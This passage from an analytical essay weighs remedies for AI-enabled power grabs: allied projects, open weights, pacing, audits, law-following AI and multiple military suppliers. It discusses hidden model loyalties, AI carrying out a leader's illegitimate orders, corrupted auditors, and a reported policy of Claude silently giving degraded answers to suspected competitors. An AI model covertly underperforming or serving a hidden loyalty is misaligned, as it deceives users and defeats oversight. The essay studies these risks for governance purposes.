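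| Someone takes control | Whether leaders obey courts in disputes about AI | The US government obeyed the order suspending its measures against Anthropic | A leader ignores a ruling and AI-run agencies carry out his orders | Courts or legislators inspect a government's AI and stop an abuse |
| Control becomes entrenched | Whether elections still remove people from power | Democrats take over Congress in 2027 | A losing party keeps control of the state's AI systems | A defeated government hands those systems over |

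The last reading comes from the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), which also reports that Democrats want action on AI. An election that changes who controls Congress is good evidence that American politics is not yet entrenched, but it is little help in predicting whether a future president with an automated civil service would accept defeat.

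Evidence for one link in the argument for a power grab shouldn't count as evidence for all of them. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but that doesn't enable it to dismiss a parliament. Governments that hand over work to AI haven't necessarily lost control either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. A tax office that uses AI for half its work and can no longer function without a particular company is more worrying than one that runs entirely on AI but switches supplier every five years.

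A reassuring sign is also weaker evidence if someone plotting a power grab could fake it. Suppose elections would look normal 99% of the time if there were no plot, and 90% of the time if there were a secret one. Someone who thought there was a 23% chance of a plot should lower that only to about 21% after seeing a normal election. The number of frontier developers and the sources of tax revenue are more useful early warnings, because they change over years and are much harder to fake.

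Outside inspection could make the hidden steps easier to see. But *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. An auditor who found a hidden loyalty would report it to the company's board, and the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

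Most of the readings in the table come from democracies, and they don't cover a power grab by an autocrat, which nonplus ranks among the two largest routes. Courts and elections do little to restrain an autocrat, so the risk depends on whether his country overtakes the democracies. Chinese models have so far trailed American ones, so a Chinese model that led by several months and that American developers could not match would be a good reason to raise the estimate. Clear evidence that an autocracy was putting advanced AI into its armed forces much faster than the democracies were would be another.

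## Do the proposed remedies spread power or concentrate it?

Most proposals for making AI safer limit who can build or use the most capable models, while most proposals for preventing a power grab give more people access to them. A government worried about both dangers has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

Suppose each developer of frontier AI has a 5% chance of losing control of its systems, and a single accident is enough for a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 5% with one developer and about 14% with three. Suppose also that the head of each developer has a 5% chance of using its AI to attempt a coup, and that the attempt fails if any rival developer resists. The chance of a successful coup is 5% with one developer but about one in 8,000 with three, because all three heads would have to take part.

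Real developers aren't independent in this way. Rivals in a race may all neglect safety, which makes accidents even more likely, and a developer with a long enough lead could defeat the others. But the example shows why people who mainly fear accidents often want few developers, while people who mainly fear coups want several.

### One project or several?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies develop frontier AI together. They would pool their money, train models at heavily secured shared sites, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Partners would join partly to get advanced chips. One precedent is the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft whose partner countries got earlier or later access depending on their tier.

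Belfield ranks this project against a private one and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says researchers disagree on the question.

He warns that a national project would significantly concentrate power, which its leaders could use to undermine democracy. He cites the Manhattan Project to show how closed such a project can be. The US government paid for it partly through a secret account hidden from Congress and the vice-president. An allied project would need public debate in several countries, and its partners would expect to see the evidence behind major decisions.

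But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners. The partners' main protection is the threat to leave, which is strong while the project still needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips but much weaker once it has enough of both. An ally that left would also lose access to the best AI and might face a former partner far stronger than itself. If an American president took over the project, no separate developer would be left to examine its systems or build defences against them.

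A single project would also attract people who want power, because running it would be the most powerful job in the world. The project could spread the benefits by licensing its model to thousands of companies, but whoever ran it could cancel the licences.

The alternative is to keep several developers at about the same level. Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each developer less time for safety work, and that a government would struggle to arrange this balance. Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless reducing other risks requires it, and to include protections against a coup in any plan to centralise. As of December 2026, rival companies still develop frontier AI, so their competition still protects against a power grab and still creates pressure to race.

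### Open models and public computing

Publishing a model's weights takes away its developer's power to decide who may use it. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives an example of a company using that power. Anthropic had a policy that let Claude silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. It dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes Anthropic for assuming the decision was its own to make. The same technique could serve a far worse purpose, such as secretly giving worse advice to a ruler's opponents.

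People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't face this danger from its developer, although the model could still contain a hidden loyalty. Open weights also leave power unequal, because people with more chips can run more copies. A ministry with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model as a newspaper with ten.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall a dangerous model afterward. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. That month, Amodei wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that Anthropic had never supported banning such models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

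That condition may exclude the models that matter most for the balance of power. A model good enough to help a newspaper or an opposition party defend its computers against a government will often be good enough to attack other people's. As frontier models improve, fewer of them will count as harmless. Laws that require safeguards could then rule out publishing the weights of the best models, even without mentioning open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

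Konwinski favours openness within limits. He proposes a research commons, an institution that would give scientists from many organisations frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, and researchers could work at the frontier without joining one of a few private laboratories. He compares this with the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it.

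The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a student could build a website on a cheap computer, while leading AI research needs far more computing power. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and its own use in the first half of 2026. A commons with a hypothetical $2 billion a year would have about a sixth as much to spend over the same period. Konwinski accepts that a commons couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to methods that richer laboratories overlook.

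A commons would therefore do more to spread knowledge than to create a rival to the leaders. Spreading knowledge could still make a power grab harder. Independent researchers could test whether common training methods produce deceptive models, and develop ways to find secret loyalties in models without relying on a company's goodwill. The new danger is that whoever pays for the commons could decide who can use it, so money from several sources would be safer than money from one government. Researchers at a meeting that Konwinski attended resolved to build such a commons, but they are still far from having the chips it would need.

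### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Pacing would limit how fast AI improves, not who may build it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers could now use an extra year or two to make AI much safer.

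He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added five principles for legislation, while still rejecting a complete pause. Hot Air, a conservative website hostile to him, gives a detailed outline:

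1. Developers assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block those that are too dangerous.
3. Evaluators from the government or a licensed organisation work inside every frontier company.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
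5. An agency sets levels of capability, and blocks models that exceed them without good enough safety and security.

The waiting period could spread power as well as prevent accidents, because it would reduce the advantage a leader gets from the same head start. Suppose AI does most AI research, each generation of models takes 30 days to build with the help of the one before, and each is 1.5 times as capable as the last. A leader four months ahead is then four generations ahead, and its model is about five times as capable as the follower's. With a 60-day wait, each generation takes 90 days, and the same four-month lead makes the leader's model only about 1.7 times as capable.

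However, a country that waits can lose ground to one that doesn't. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, three waits would use up a nine-month lead over rivals who worked just as fast without waiting.

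Amodei therefore wants to restrict China at the same time. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation (training a model on a leading model's output). These restrictions would preserve an American lead while American companies slowed down, but they would also concentrate power internationally. Measures against distillation could hurt small developers outside China too, since it is one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

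Pacing would also give a great deal of power to the agency that can block models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan explains how to restrain AI but not the officials in charge of it, Freedom Bunker reports. This objection is serious because a federal judge found that the US government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and the power to block models would give the government a new way to punish a company for criticism. The administrative process that Amodei wants would help only if a company could challenge a decision before an independent court.

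Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If every country obeyed such a ban, nobody could use superintelligence to take power. But a country that cheated successfully would have no competitors, so governments would need inspectors who could find hidden data centres in countries that don't trust one another.

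Anthropic has begun to apply some of these principles to itself. It assesses the risks of training models and using them internally, works with embedded evaluators, and is trying a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one it wants Congress to require. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, which makes it somewhat better evidence of caution than the summer's pauses, but outsiders can't easily tell it from an ordinary missed deadline. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

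The White House accord recommends outside auditors but can't compel anyone to use them. California already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Legislation in Congress had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the president may still oppose new rules.

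### Do these rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Critics on the left and the right accuse Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) puts the economic argument best. A company that adopts a costly precaution on its own is at a disadvantage. If the government requires its competitors to do the same, the disadvantage disappears, and the company gains an advantage if it can comply for less than they can. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

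Il Foglio also borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the former because they wanted sobriety and the latter because they wanted the legal shops closed. It argues that in the AI industry the same company plays both roles. Amodei could therefore be entirely sincere about safety and still benefit from the rules he proposes.

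How much he would benefit depends on who has to comply. Suppose compliance costs every developer $50 million a year. That is about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, but 10% for a company with $500 million in revenue. The cost would matter little at the frontier, because a new competitor there already needs many billions of dollars for compute. The danger is greatest for smaller developers just below the frontier, which could otherwise grow.

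Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports falls "entirely or disproportionately" on frontier companies. "Disproportionately" leaves some room for rules that also affect other companies. Hot Air claims that a sample bill circulated by Anthropic covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of the compute in a current frontier model and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. This claim needs to be checked against the bill, but if it is right, the rules would reach well beyond the leading companies. A threshold that rose as frontier models used more compute would greatly weaken the objection.

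Other parts of the proposal are harder to explain as protection for Anthropic. According to InfoCom, Amodei wants companies that comply with the new rules to remain liable for the harm they cause, and states to stay free to pass stricter laws. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits and, like some of Anthropic's opponents in the industry, for a single set of national rules.

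Agreements between companies raise a problem of competition law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for a waiver a ruse.

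Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies can gain from slowing down together even if nobody becomes safer. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on new models, mostly to win customers from each other. If they agree to wait a year, both keep their money and their customers, who have to keep using the old models. An agreement sincerely meant to improve safety might look exactly the same.

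But competition law can also prevent useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety tests and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks. Neither requires companies to agree on what they sell or when, but Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case may stop companies from trying them even when they are clearly beneficial. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem, and quotes one leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did so too.

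Congress could avoid most of this by setting the same waiting period for everyone, since companies would then have nothing to agree on. Amodei prefers this approach, arguing in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* that regulation works best because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. But a law would still leave open who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning.

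Embedded evaluators could become another form of self-regulation. Amodei based his September proposal on banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking law at the University of Wyoming, points out in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) that these supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, replace its managers or close. The evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. If a company chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their findings, Hill thinks they would look like an internal compliance department.

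The November proposal addresses only part of this, by letting the government license evaluators and block models. Hill notes that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, often get too close to the banks they supervise, and impose costs that large banks can bear more easily than small ones. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with that much to lose may hesitate to publish bad news about its customer, so it would be safer for a public body to choose the evaluators and collect their fees from the industry.

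### Selling the best models and teaching them the law

Cotra suggests two rules aimed at companies that might become more powerful than their governments. One would require developers to sell any model they use internally. The head of a company could then no longer keep the best AI for himself, and rivals, officials and journalists could use the same model against him.

One objection to this rule is that some models are too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview conflict with the rule, as does its recent decision to hold back new frontier models from general release until it is better at detecting misuse. These restrictions may make outsiders safer, but they may also widen the gap between what Anthropic's staff can use and what everyone else can.

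A developer could comply without selling a dangerous model if it also didn't use the model internally. Cotra's rule would then work like the waiting period, because the developer couldn't use a model too dangerous for customers to help build its successor. The developer would still need an exception for studying the model and making it safe, and outside evaluators would have to check that it didn't use the exception for ordinary research. Another weakness is price, since a rival company could afford the best model at $1 million a day but a local newspaper couldn't.

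Cotra's other rule would require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. Such an AI could refuse to help with a power grab, as officials and soldiers have done in failed coups. The legal research institute LawAI has published an article and held a workshop on this kind of "law-following AI", but much of the technical and legal work remains.

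Training AI to obey the law isn't always enough to prevent a power grab. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would make it less productive. No law forbids building a secret loyalty into the next model, so the AI complies when the company's head orders it to. Forethought therefore also recommends specific rules, such as training research AI to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.

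Law-following AI also shifts power from companies to whoever makes the law. In a working democracy that is an improvement, but a ruler who controls parliament could legalise each step of a takeover before ordering it. In a dictatorship, law-following AI would reliably enforce the dictator's laws. Rules against illegitimate uses of power would cover more of these cases, but they require the AI to judge whether its own government is acting legitimately. Anthropic included such a rule in Claude's constitution, but tests of current models give little reason to trust these rules by themselves.

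### Auditors, suppliers and shared access

Because a model's refusals may fail, Forethought also wants checks on the people who build and buy it. Auditors would look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Security systems would stop even senior executives from altering a model or using a version that lacks safeguards. Developers would have to disclose what their models can do and what they themselves use their compute for, so that outsiders would notice if much of it went to a secret project.

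Auditors need deep access, which makes them attractive to spies. Someone who can read a developer's code and weights can also steal them, and a corrupt auditor could certify a model he knows is disloyal. Several independent teams would be harder to corrupt than one, but each additional team is another way for secrets to leak.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several developers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. With four equal suppliers, one disloyal developer would control a quarter of the automated forces. That could still be enough for a coup if the other forces did nothing, since Davidson thinks a tenth of an army might suffice. Having several suppliers helps mainly because the other three suppliers' systems could detect and resist the attack. The Pentagon uses AI from more than one company, but it has reduced its own choice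 by excluding Anthropic.

Sharing the best models with several independent groups would also protect against the danger that only the plotter can understand what is happening. Forethought wants legislatures as well as executives to have their own technical experts. Suppose a president proposes a 900-page law on automating the civil service. A parliamentary committee with an equally capable AI could discover that three clauses together put every ministry's software under his personal control. Courts could use similar AI to examine the government's technical evidence. But if the committee and the courts both relied on a model from the company helping the president, the model might leave those clauses out of its summary.

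### Combining the remedies

The proposals act on different links in the chain from expensive models to lasting rule, and each creates a risk of its own:

| Proposal | Link it could weaken | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint allied project | Someone takes control | No rival is left if someone does |
| Open weights | One developer gains a lasting lead | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Public research compute | Few can afford frontier AI | Its funders choose who may use it |
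| Waiting period | One developer gains a lasting lead | A country that doesn't wait may overtake |
| Power to block models | Someone takes control | A government blocks companies that oppose it |
| Sale of internal models | One developer gains a lasting lead | Buyers gain dangerous abilities |
| Law-following AI | AI replaces people who might refuse | Whoever makes the law commands the AI |
| Audits | Someone takes control | Spies or plotters corrupt the auditors |
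| Several military suppliers | Someone takes control | Armed forces have more systems to protect |

None of them acts directly on entrenchment, although several would make it harder for a ruler to reach that point.

Governments can reduce some of these risks by combining the proposals. A waiting period gives auditors time to examine a new model before it shapes the next one, and audits show whether a company is secretly breaking the waiting period. An agency with the power to block models is less dangerous if courts can overrule it and legislators have AI good enough to help them question its reasons. Other combinations increase the danger. If a government allowed only one project, banned open weights and kept its safety tests secret, it could defend each measure as a precaution, but together they would give whoever ran the project nearly everything needed to seize power.

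Timing also matters. Forethought thinks protections have to be in place before AI can give real help with a coup, and accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them while taking power. But it points out that some protections take more than one person to cancel, and thinks others would be harder to remove if their supporters had implemented them efficiently and argued for them convincingly. It also argues that even powerful people have good reason to support strict rules while they don't know who would end up in charge. The heads of the leading American laboratories don't know this as long as their laboratories are within a few months of one another. A head who expected to pull far ahead would have much less reason to support strict rules.
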